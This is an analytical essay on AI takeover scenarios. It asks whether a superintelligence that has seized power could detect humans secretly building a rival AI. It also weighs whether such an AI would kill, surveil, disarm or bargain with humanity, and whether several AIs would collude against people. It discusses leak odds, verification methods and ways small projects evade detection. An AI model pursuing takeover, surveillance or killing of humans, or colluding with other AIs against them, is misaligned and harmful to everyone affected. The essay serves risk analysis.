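Flerov was right, but his evidence was weaker than it seems from the story. The Soviet Union had suspended its own nuclear research in 1941 because most of its physicists were doing war work, and the Americans could have stopped publishing for the same reason. Flerov also pointed to a silence in Germany, where the nuclear effort was much weaker. Lowenhaupt describes it as handicapped by poor coordination and "paltry official backing", and it fell just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Flerov could therefore infer little from silence about how large a project was or how far it had got.

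Soviet intelligence already knew more than Flerov did. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), also drawing on Holloway, reports that a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* dates the first Soviet reports of the British and American efforts to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. It is unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have changed anything. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets the method of detonating a bomb by implosion and a sketch of the American bomb with its important dimensions.

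The silence in the journals thus revealed the outline of the project, and Fuchs supplied the details. An incumbent might need only the outline, since it could investigate any field where publication dropped. But to notice a drop, it would need a record of normal activity. If human researchers had never published much under its rule, they could start a secret project without a noticeable drop in publication.

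One observer can also detect a project that another misses. German physicists held by the British at Farm Hall, an English country house, were astonished to hear of the bombing of Hiroshima. By then, Soviet spies had been reporting on the bomb for almost four years.

### Stealth aircraft and a published theory

The crucial idea behind stealth aircraft was never secret. *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 1962) set out a mathematical theory of how electromagnetic waves scatter from objects with edges. The Soviet authorities let Ufimtsev publish it because they saw no significant military or economic value in the work. The US Air Force had the book translated, and Denys Overholser, an engineer at the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed, realised that the theory could be used to calculate how strongly an aircraft would reflect radar. Designers could then compare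 shapes before building anything.

The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* reports that in his memoirs Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret development laboratory, credited Ufimtsev's work with "the idea that redefined aerial warfare". The Soviet Union produced the theory, but the Americans were the first to build an operational stealth aircraft with it.

An incumbent could make the same mistake with an idea of its own. Ufimtsev's theory suggests that an incumbent is safe from a discovery it has already made only if it has also recognised what the discovery is good for, which is a stricter test than the one used earlier in this report. A superintelligence would probably have connected the theory with aircraft design much sooner than Soviet officials did. However, it would have to do this for every idea it had ever published or allowed others to publish, and reading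 a published paper leaves much less evidence than stealing a secret one.

Richelson (2013) compiled more than 60 declassified documents, which show that the Nevada test site known as Area 51 played a central role in the Air Force's stealth programmes of the 1970s and 1980s. The F-117, the first of these aircraft to enter service, flew in June 1981, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until November 1988. The American government had announced in 1980 that it was developing stealth technology, so foreign observers knew about the project in outline, although the details stayed hidden for longer.

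### A weapons programme that stayed hidden

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying precedent for an incumbent. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

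They had received a strong clue ten years earlier, in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western experts, who could not visit the facility or examine the victims, disagreed for years about whether to believe that explanation. An incumbent that governed the city could have examined both within days.

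The Soviet state also protected the programme through its control of borders, newspapers and police. Human researchers hiding from an incumbent would have no such protection, because the incumbent would hold that control. The case shows that very large projects can stay hidden from a rival abroad, but it is much weaker evidence that people could hide one from their own rulers.

### How the risk of a leak grows with size

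A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each of *n* people has a yearly chance *p* of exposing a project, whether by defecting, talking carelessly or getting caught. If these chances are independent, the project stays hidden for *t* years with probability:

(1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of exposing a project, a project of 500 people has about a 0.7 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year, while a project of ten has about a 90 per cent chance. Over five years, the smaller project's chance falls to about 61 per cent.

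*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the people AI companies credited for several well-known models, which gives an idea of how many people are involved in building one. The table uses three of these counts and also shows what would happen if people were ten times as discreet.

| People | Hidden for a year, if *p* is 1% | Hidden for a year, if *p* is 0.1% |
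|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 85 (core contributors to GPT-4) | 43% | 92% |
| 287 (all listed contributors to GPT-4) | 6% | 75% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,254 (all listed contributors to Gemini) | 0.0003% | 29% |

These counts probably leave out many people who could expose a project, such as those who build the data centre or work for its suppliers. But a secret project would not need staff to turn its model into a product.

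The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the Soviet biological programme employed 30,000 people for 15 years before one decisive defection, the chance that any one person would expose it in a given year was about one in 450,000. At that rate, a project of 500 people would have a 99.9 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year. That is surely too high for most projects, because the rate comes from a famously well-kept secret.

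The chances are not independent either. The founders of a small group can choose people they have trusted for years, but a group that grows to 500 has to admit strangers. A single discovery, such as a suspicious invoice, can also expose everyone at once, however loyal they are. The number of people needed may also fall. Baker and colleagues point out that AI systems are taking over more of the engineering in AI research, which would leave fewer employees to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. They still expect some people to remain, for instance as managers or data centre maintenance staff.

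### How small a dangerous project could be

Small projects are easier to hide, so the value of detection depends on how small a project could build a dangerous AI. The computing power needed for a given level of ability has been falling as researchers find better algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the requirement for language models fell by a factor of about three each year. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated a faster decline.

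If a training run requires *C* operations now and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will require *C* / *r*ᵗ operations after *t* years. At Ho and colleagues' rate, where *r* is 3, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, since 3⁵ is 243. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²² a year. Finishing the run in a year would take about 8,000 such chips today and about 33 in five years. If each chip draws a kilowatt, the power needed falls from 8 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes, to 33 kilowatts.

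Such trends cannot continue indefinitely. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, the same run would need 10²¹ operations after five years and 10¹⁶ after ten. The chip in this example could perform 10¹⁶ operations in 25 seconds, which seems implausibly short for training a comparable model.

The calculation also concerns a fixed level of ability, that of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, which is not necessarily a superintelligence. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. If it took 10³⁰ today and the requirement fell threefold each year, it would reach 4 × 10²³ in about 13 years.

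Progress might be slower under an incumbent. The improvements behind these estimates came from thousands of researchers who shared many of their results and could test ideas on large computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that rules on experiments that use a lot of computation could slow improvements in what a given amount of hardware can do. An incumbent that owned the large computers could restrict such experiments without rules. It could also stop humans from getting better chips, but it would have more trouble taking away an algorithm that people already knew.

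The claim that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware is more controversial. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for it in his "Foom and Doom" posts (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered approach that is closer to the way the brain learns than to present language models. He cites the human brain as evidence that such an approach exists and does not require a giant data centre. He also expects that once researchers find it, they will need little further work to get from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one.

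A rough calculation gives this view some support. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and may do the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, though this common guess could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. At that rate, it performs about 10²⁴ operations in the 30 years it takes a newborn to become an experienced scientist, which is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the example above.

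There are several reasons to doubt the conclusion. The brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and researchers might need a great deal of computing to find an equally good design. So far, the most capable AI systems have come from projects with enormous computers. A superintelligence would also be far more capable than a brain, and running one could take far more hardware. AI research is largely digital, so an incumbent could search for compact designs much faster than humans. If a compact design exists, the incumbent may well have found it already, and would then know to watch small computers as well as large ones.

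A newcomer with the same design as the incumbent would also start with a few machines against the incumbent's millions. That would make the newcomer easier to absorb, though less so if it could spread to other machines before the incumbent noticed. If Byrnes is right, the incumbent is in most danger when the newcomer uses a design the incumbent has not discovered, because it would be looking for large projects while a small one was succeeding.

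### What verification researchers have found

A working paper by Baker and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, which draws on earlier studies and 18 interviews with experts, describes two things a state must do to check whether another is obeying an agreement on AI. It must confirm that the AI work the other state has declared is what that state says it is, and that there is no undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres. A rational violator will choose whichever part of the verification system is least likely to catch it, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest part.

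Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking. One relies on security features inside AI chips, and two use attached devices or nearby sensors. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Satellite images, suppliers' records, financial audits and public information could also point inspectors towards a suspicious site. Baker and colleagues treat these as supplements because each is narrow in scope or clearly possible to evade.

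If each of the six methods independently had an even chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 98 per cent of the time. But if all six shared the same weakness, they would do no better than one. The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but Baker and colleagues consider their reliability unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The technical methods still need a lot of research, and a determined state could probably get around them today.

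The proposals cover only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller projects would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computers. Training spread over many small sites is harder to find by inspection, though it would tend to involve more people. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could indefinitely prevent a particular AI capability from spreading, because chips become more numerous and powerful while algorithms become more efficient. They think verification should focus on the most advanced systems and give people time to prepare defences before others can build them too.

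This advice would help an incumbent less than it helps states. A state can hope to have better defences by the time a dangerous capability spreads. An incumbent could improve its defences too, but if the capability is building a rival superintelligence, the incumbent would need to be sure that it could withstand one.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that depends on detection, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on power by building a superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They would begin with espionage and could move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort,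 physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in roughly this position.

To sabotage a project, a rival has to know it exists, where it is and roughly how close it is to success. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this feasible because they expect such a project to need a huge data centre that satellites could easily see. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was complying. Hendrycks and colleagues say such inspections could help in the far future, when AI development might need less computing power or be less centralised.

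The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that states could reliably identify an attempt to build superintelligence. He observes that AI companies are not trying very hard to hide their work now, and that development might not always need conspicuous data centres. A state might also suspect a rival's project but not be confident enough to risk a war over it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would make it dangerously unstable.

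MAIM would be one-sided between an incumbent and humans, because only the incumbent could disable the other side's projects. It would not have to worry much about retaliation, so it could act on weaker suspicions than a state could, but it still could not sabotage a project it had not found. If the incumbent were a group of superintelligences, something closer to the original MAIM might develop among its members, and each would have to consider whether another was secretly helping humans.

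### A superintelligent observer

Most of the difficulties in these proposals arise because the observer is a foreign state, which has to respect borders and commercial secrets and trust chips that someone else designed. An incumbent superintelligence could ignore the borders and secrets, and might design the chips itself. Baker and colleagues warn that the security features in existing chips can probably be hacked. Human engineers would find it much harder to hack features that a superintelligence had designed to resist them.

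An incumbent could also investigate far more suspicions than any human agency. Suppose one group in a million is building a newcomer, and a test flags 99 per cent of such groups but also 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among ten million groups, it would flag about ten dangerous ones and 100,000 harmless ones. An intelligence agency would struggle to examine so many. An incumbent could apply a second test with the same error rates, and if its errors were independent of the first test's, only about 1,000 harmless groups would remain. A third such test would leave about ten. The incumbent would need three independent kinds of evidence and would have to pay for the monitoring.

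How much evidence the incumbent could collect depends on whose technology humans use. If they did their research on its chips and networks, it could routinely see their programs, messages and purchases. It would then have little need for indirect evidence such as staffing, electricity use or sudden silences, because it could see the work itself. A group that stopped using its networks would stand out, much as the American physicists did when they stopped publishing on fission, provided nearly everyone else stayed on the networks. If millions of people already lived without them, one more group would attract little attention.

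Humans who still had their own computers would be harder to watch, particularly if the computers dated from before the incumbent took power. The incumbent might not know how many had survived. But old machines break down, and buying replacement parts would leave a record. Unless humans could make their own chips, they would have fewer working machines each year, though better algorithms would make each one more useful. If each year a tenth of the machines failed and the computing needed to train a dangerous model fell by two-thirds, humans could train 2.7 times as many such models as the year before.

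Intelligence would help less if the incumbent did not know which signs mattered. If it expected a newcomer to need thousands of chips, it would look for large electricity bills and might overlook a group whose new design needed only thirty. The incumbent could guard against this by looking for any unexplained change in behaviour, but that would produce many more false alarms.

The incumbent would also have to find the project in time. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance each month of detecting a particular group. If the group needs two years to build a new system, it has about an 8 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. If it needs only three months, the chance is about 73 per cent. Byrnes thinks the last stage, from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one, could be short, so even an incumbent that had known about a group for years might see nothing alarming until very near the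 end.

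## What an incumbent would do if it could not rule out surprise

A newcomer that humans built in secret would still have to survive against an incumbent superintelligence with far more computers. The outcome would depend on how fast the newcomer grew and how soon the incumbent noticed it.

### Whether a newcomer could catch up

Let one number stand for each system's capability, such as the amount of useful research it can do in a day. A newcomer starts with a thousandth of the incumbent's capability and doubles every month. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so if the incumbent stands still, the newcomer draws level after about 10 months. If the incumbent doubles every two months, the newcomer gains one doubling on it only every two months and needs about 20. For a starting gap *G*, a newcomer that doubles every *a* months and an incumbent that doubles every *b* months, the time to parity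 is:

*T* = log₂ *G* / (1/*a* − 1/*b*)

| Incumbent (the newcomer doubles monthly) | Newcomer starts at a thousandth | Newcomer starts at a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 10 months | 20 months |
| Doubles every three months | 15 months | 30 months |
| Doubles every two months | 20 months | 40 months |
| Doubles every month | Never | Never |

Growth rates matter more than the size of the gap. A newcomer that starts a thousand times further behind needs only twice as long to catch up, but one that grows no faster than the incumbent never does.

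Either the incumbent or the newcomer could grow faster. The incumbent would know more about improving AI and would own the factories. However, it might already have made the easy improvements, or it might avoid changing itself because a changed version might not share its goals. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* lists this problem among many things that could slow an AI's growth. Another guesses that an AI able to do all AI research could approach the limits of ordinary supercomputers in about six months, with algorithms becoming a hundred million times more efficient. That is a doubling roughly every week, although the commenter does not take this part of the estimate very seriously. At that rate, a newcomer could close a thousandfold gap in about ten weeks if the incumbent had already reached the limit. The two systems would then be equally efficient per chip, but the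 incumbent would still have far more chips.

Growth also makes a newcomer easier to find. If it grew a thousandfold by adding hardware, the 33 chips of the earlier example would become 33,000, and their power use would rise from 33 kilowatts to 33 megawatts. Suppose the incumbent has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the newcomer in the first month, and this chance doubles each month along with the newcomer's size. The newcomer then has about an 18 per cent chance of going unnoticed for seven months. By then it has only an eighth of the incumbent's capability, and the incumbent is certain to notice it in the eighth month. A newcomer that grew entirely through better algorithms would not become easier to find in this way.

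A newcomer could also win without matching the incumbent. The program that beat KataGo was a weak Go player that exploited a flaw in KataGo's play. A newcomer that found a similar flaw in the incumbent's judgement, or in the software that ran its power stations, might not need to match it in anything else. Theft would help it too. If it started at a thousandth of the incumbent's size, capturing 1 per cent of the incumbent's computers would immediately make it eleven times as large.

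Meanwhile, the incumbent could cut the newcomer's power, seize its chips or bomb its building. If it got the newcomer's design, it could run any improved algorithm on its own millions of machines and gain far more than the newcomer had. In the 20-month case, an incumbent that noticed the newcomer in the third month would have well over a year to do these things. So the most dangerous newcomers are those that can hide while they grow or do decisive damage early.

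### How secure a victory is

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on circumstances, because a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today. Domination may also require being invulnerable to future attacks, which is harder than being able to destroy everyone else. By that standard, an incumbent that could not rule out surprise would not be sure it had a decisive strategic advantage, even if nobody could currently resist it.

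The United States had a lesser advantage of this kind as the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. It did not use its weapons to stop the Soviet bomb project.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a LessWrong post about a world with many AIs under human control, argues that the first to attack would probably win. A commenter replied that if an attacker could defeat all its rivals, someone with the same abilities could prevent rivals from arising. If prevention is too hard, the AI that attacks first and wins cannot stop a later one from displacing it. The author answered that prevention might be possible but still difficult and bloody.

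An incumbent that has suppressed every rival for fifty years has some evidence that it can suppress the next one. That evidence is good only if the next rival resembles the earlier ones, and an unforeseen design might not.

### A small risk over a long time

An incumbent might accept a small risk if it planned only a few years ahead, but small risks add up over a long reign. If an unforeseen newcomer has a 0.1 per cent chance of overthrowing the incumbent each year, the chance of an overthrow within *t* years is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Over 1,000 years, that is 63 per cent.

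The chance might fall as the incumbent learned more, and how fast it fell would make a great difference:

| Yearly chance of overthrow | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% at first, a half of that after 100 years, a third after 200, and so on | 7% | 21% | 60% |
| 0.1% in the first century, halving with each new century | 10% | 18% | 18% |

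In the last row, almost all the danger comes in the first few centuries, and an incumbent that survives them is likely to last indefinitely. In the middle row, the incumbent keeps learning but never becomes safe. It would have trouble telling which row described its situation, because a thousand years without a serious challenge would be quite likely in either.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the best-known case for expecting great stability. It argues that AI could make it feasible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, provided that the institution could defend itself against outside threats. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, such an institution would need to keep its average yearly risk of overthrow to about one in ten million. Digital copies can protect its values from decay, but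 they do not help it predict what humans will invent, so the condition that it can defend itself against outside threats assumes much of what is in dispute here.

How much the incumbent minds a distant overthrow depends on its goals. If it values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, a constant 0.1 per cent yearly risk of overthrow reduces the total value it expects by about 2 per cent. If it discounts the future by only one part in a million each year, the same risk reduces that total by 99.9 per cent. A patient incumbent therefore has much more reason to do something about human researchers.

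### Killing people or watching them

Soares thought an incumbent superintelligence would find it easier to destroy humanity than to monitor it or withstand the next superintelligence humans built. The replies to his post are mainly about how much effort those alternatives would take.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Soares to talk about quantities. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He granted that a weak AI might find it hard to ensure that humans were no threat without killing them, but he thought the threat to a very powerful AI was negligible. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion.

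Another commenter responded to Soares's footnote about monitoring. The commenter argued that "multiple superintelligent AI police per human" would not use much energy compared with the humans' own bodies, let alone compared with a trillionth of the AI's resources. The police could also look after the humans' habitat and run its technical infrastructure. They would be copies of the same impregnable AI and robots that the AI society used everywhere else.

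An incumbent that had surrounded the sun with solar collectors could power hundreds of police for every person with a trillionth of the sun's output. The sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a trillionth of that, shared among eight billion people, is nearly 50 kilowatts each. This assumes each officer uses about 100 watts, as a human body does.

An incumbent that had just taken power would have far fewer resources. Three police for every person, at 100 watts each, would use about 2.4 terawatts, or roughly two thirds of the electricity the world generates now. Soares's footnote is therefore more plausible for the first months or years after a takeover, and the reply is more plausible later. This is bad for humans, because the incumbent has to survive the early period first.

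Monitoring has to be reliable as well as cheap. If each of eight billion people had a one in a trillion chance per year of getting a newcomer past the police, the combined risk would be about 0.8 per cent a year, eight times the risk in the example above. Most people would never try, so there would be far fewer opportunities than this, but identical police might all share one blind spot. The police would also be powerful themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman discussed how hard it would be to prevent coups once AI is key to the military and police. He was talking about governments, but an incumbent that created billions of superintelligent police would also have to be very sure of their loyalty.

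Soares did not argue these points at length. He replied to Christiano that he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, leaving little time for drawn-out fights over resources. He also thought humanity was unlikely to survive confined to the solar system at a permanently low level of technology. The commenter who had proposed the police answered that an AI could avoid both restrictions without giving up much. Soares said several times that his post was meant only to explain what an AI wholly indifferent to humans would do, and that whether an AI would care slightly about them was a separate question.

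Christiano considers that separate question the crux. If both the threat from humans and the resources needed to contain it are tiny, even a very weak preference for or against human survival outweighs them. Redwood Research similarly estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its long-run resources. Still, it guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die, on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Part of that risk comes from AIs that kill to gain or keep power, which weaker AIs would have more reason to do. These are rough guesses on a very speculative subject.

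Killing people has drawbacks that Soares's comparison leaves out. An attack that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave 80 million people with a strong reason to build a rival, though they would probably have no chip industry, which might matter more than their motive. Redwood Research also notes that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. And the incumbent could not undo the killing if it later regretted it, perhaps because humans had turned out to know something useful.

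### Removing the means

An incumbent could deny people advanced chips and large supplies of energy but otherwise let them live as they liked, instead of killing them or watching everything they do. This would require less foresight than ordinary policing, because nobody can train a rival AI of any design without a computer.

The incumbent would have to decide how much computing hardware to forbid. It could leave people their laptops if a dangerous newcomer needed 30,000 chips, but if 30 were enough, it would have to take away most computers and the tools for making new ones. An incumbent that did not know the minimum would be inclined to set the limit far too low, because an unnecessary ban would do it almost no harm. People could then lose nearly all modern technology to guard against a design that did not exist. The incumbent could reduce the harm to them by running hospitals and other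 services on machines they could not reprogram.

It could also prepare for attacks without knowing what they would be. It might keep copies of itself in many places, store some of them offline, maintain spare factories and give no single system control over everything. If each of five sites independently had a 10 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all five would be one in 100,000. If the sites shared a flaw that caused them all to be lost together, that chance would return to 10 per cent.

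Using different designs at different sites would reduce the number of shared flaws, but systems with different designs might develop different goals and become the incumbent's rivals. Distance is a safer protection. A newcomer on Earth would take about four years to reach a copy orbiting the nearest star, even at the speed of light. Once an incumbent had spread that far, it might lose a planet to a human surprise rather than everything, and it would have less reason to worry about what people on Earth were doing.

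### Why a bargain might fail

Humans could instead promise not to build a newcomer in return for safety and a share of the resources. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* is the standard account in political science of why such bargains fail. It starts from the observation that war destroys things both sides want, so there should be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting.

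Let the disputed resources equal 100. If the incumbent has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost it 2 and cost humans 3, fighting is worth 93 to the incumbent and 2 to humans. Any peaceful split that gives humans between 2 and 7 leaves both sides better off. More generally, if *p* is the incumbent's chance of winning, and *c*ᵢ and *c*ₕ are the two sides' costs as fractions of the whole, both sides gain if the incumbent's share *x* satisfies:

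*p* − *c*ᵢ < *x* < *p* + *c*ₕ

Fearon's main reasons why rational parties may still fight are private information and the inability to make binding promises. Both apply to human inventions.

Suppose humans have a secret project that cuts the incumbent's chance of winning to 80 per cent. War is now worth 17 to the humans, but the incumbent still believes its chance is 95 per cent, so it will offer them at most 7. The humans could correct its mistake by showing it the project, but then it could destroy the project. Merely claiming to have a project would not convince it, because humans without one would make the same claim.

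The other problem arises even if nobody has a secret. The humans may sincerely accept a share of 2 today, but if they later build a newcomer that makes the sides equal, they will be able to demand about 50. They cannot bind their grandchildren to the old terms. If an attack now would end the risk for good, how likely must such a newcomer be before the incumbent prefers war? With a peaceful share of 98, the incumbent should attack once the probability *r* of a newcomer is high enough that:

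98(1 − *r*) + 50*r* < 93

This holds when *r* is above about 10 per cent. A yearly chance of 0.1 per cent takes about 110 years to accumulate to 10 per cent, so an incumbent that cared only about the next few decades would keep the peace, while a more patient one might not.

Overwhelming strength does not remove the problem. If both sides together would lose only a billionth of the resources in a war, about a two in a billion chance of an equal newcomer would be enough to justify an attack by the incumbent. Greater strength makes a successful surprise less likely, but it also reduces the losses from war. Christiano's point about small preferences matters a great deal when the losses and risks are this small, because a slight dislike of killing people could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

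*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to conflict between humans and AI systems. The two sides may well disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the war would involve new kinds of weapons, and humans and AIs may analyse information differently. Growing AI capabilities also keep shifting the balance of power, so neither side can trust a deal to last. The essay is mainly about AIs that are gaining power relative to humans. After an AI takeover, the sudden shift in power that would break a deal would instead come from a human invention.

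Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the period before any takeover as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. Each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, as corporations can. In an earlier version of the article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein (2024) argues that a long series of small, mutually beneficial transactions would then keep the peace, because the gains from trade far exceed those from war.

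A right simply not to be harmed would be less useful. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, humans could not credibly promise to respect such a right, especially as AI capabilities improved, and even a credible promise would solve only some versions of the dilemma.

After a takeover, nobody could enforce the incumbent's promises. Trade might not restrain it either, since Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to take humans apart once it can turn their atoms into better trading partners. But humans may still have something to sell if the incumbent cannot foresee everything they will invent. The commenter who proposed the police also mentions humans' value for trade and science. An incumbent could offer generous rewards for new ideas and even larger ones for reports of secret projects.

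Rewards of this kind could work better than threats. If the rewards raised each member's yearly chance of exposing a ten-person project from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the project's chance of staying hidden for five years would fall from 95 to about 61 per cent. The rewards would not tempt people who thought a successful newcomer would give them far more, or who wanted to be rid of the incumbent whatever they had to give up.

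### Caution or a first strike

An incumbent could become more careful if it is unsure what capabilities humans have now, or more aggressive if it is unsure what capabilities they will have later.

If humans might already have a dangerous weapon or a hidden newcomer, the incumbent has a reason not to attack, because an attack could provoke them to use it. If an attack had a 1 per cent chance of triggering something that destroyed half of what the incumbent had, its expected loss would be 0.5 per cent. Uncertainty about future inventions is a reason to attack sooner, because every year of waiting gives humans more time. If waiting carried a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of total loss, the expected loss from waiting would exceed that from attacking after about five years.

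An incumbent could avoid both dangers by quietly searching for hidden weapons before deciding whether to attack. The search would make a later attack safer and might show that no attack was necessary. The incumbent might begin with reversible steps, such as restricting chips, and keep killing as a last resort. However, the humans would see the search, and those who did have a hidden weapon would have to decide whether to use it before the incumbent found it.

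People who wanted to deter an incumbent would therefore do best to convince it that they could hurt it now and would not become more dangerous later. Researchers with a half-finished newcomer, by contrast, can do little harm today but might do a great deal in a year, which gives the incumbent the strongest reason to strike.

A weak incumbent would probably be more violent than a strong one, because it could do less monitoring, would have fewer copies in safe places, and might be destroyed by a single surprise. But if it was confident of surviving long enough to grow strong, it could tolerate the risk for a while. The worst case for humans is an incumbent that is powerful enough to kill them but would still consider itself at risk while they lived.

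### Several incumbents

A group of superintelligences would share an interest in stopping newcomers, since a newcomer that overthrew them could take everything they had. They might police humans together. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests universal surveillance by a coalition of loosely cooperating AIs as one way to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

Disagreements among AIs would not necessarily help humans. In the comments on Soares's post, one person argues that several AIs could negotiate a division of the universe without humanity. Another expects competing AIs to unite against humans, and points out that the colonial powers constantly fought one another while conquering other peoples. A third doubts that AIs would find it easier to cooperate with each other than with humans, particularly if the humans had AI tools.

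Rivalry between AIs could also endanger humans who posed no threat. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner would gain the AIs almost nothing collectively, but it could give one of them a much larger share of resources. An AI in such a race might take resources that people needed to live, even though a single secure incumbent could spare those people by giving up almost nothing.

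The main opportunity for human inventors is that one incumbent might support them against the rest. France supported the American rebels against Britain in this way, secretly supplying arms from 1776 and joining the war on their side in 1778.

The weakest member of the group would have the most to gain. Suppose, for example, that it controlled 10 per cent of the group's resources and could help humans build a newcomer with a 20 per cent chance of defeating the other members. If success would give it 60 per cent and failure would leave it with nothing, helping would leave it with 12 per cent on average. A member that already had 40 per cent would refuse the same gamble. If each of five members independently had a 10 per cent chance of being willing to help, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 41 per cent.

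Such a sponsor could provide most of what a human project lacks, including chips, a place to hide and inside knowledge of how the other incumbents watch for trouble. It would probably want control of the newcomer in return. If it got control, the project would no longer be a human innovation in the sense used here, and the humans would be helping one superintelligence against another. Without control, the sponsor would be taking a serious risk. France took a risk when it helped the Americans, and the cost added to the debts that led to the French Revolution.

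The other incumbents would expect some of this and watch one another as well as the humans. Watching one another would be harder, because the suspects would be about as capable as the observers. They might agree to inspect one another's data centres, but each would worry that the inspectors were looking for weaknesses. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that humanity could survive a standoff between a handful of superintelligences controlled by different governments, but not indefinitely without better ways to cooperate than anyone has yet proposed. It compares this to the nuclear standoff, which has lasted so far with only nine participants. Incumbents that ruled for themselves would face a similar problem, which they could make easier by keeping their number small. That would give them another reason to stop humans from building a new superintelligence, even one that promised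 to join them peacefully.
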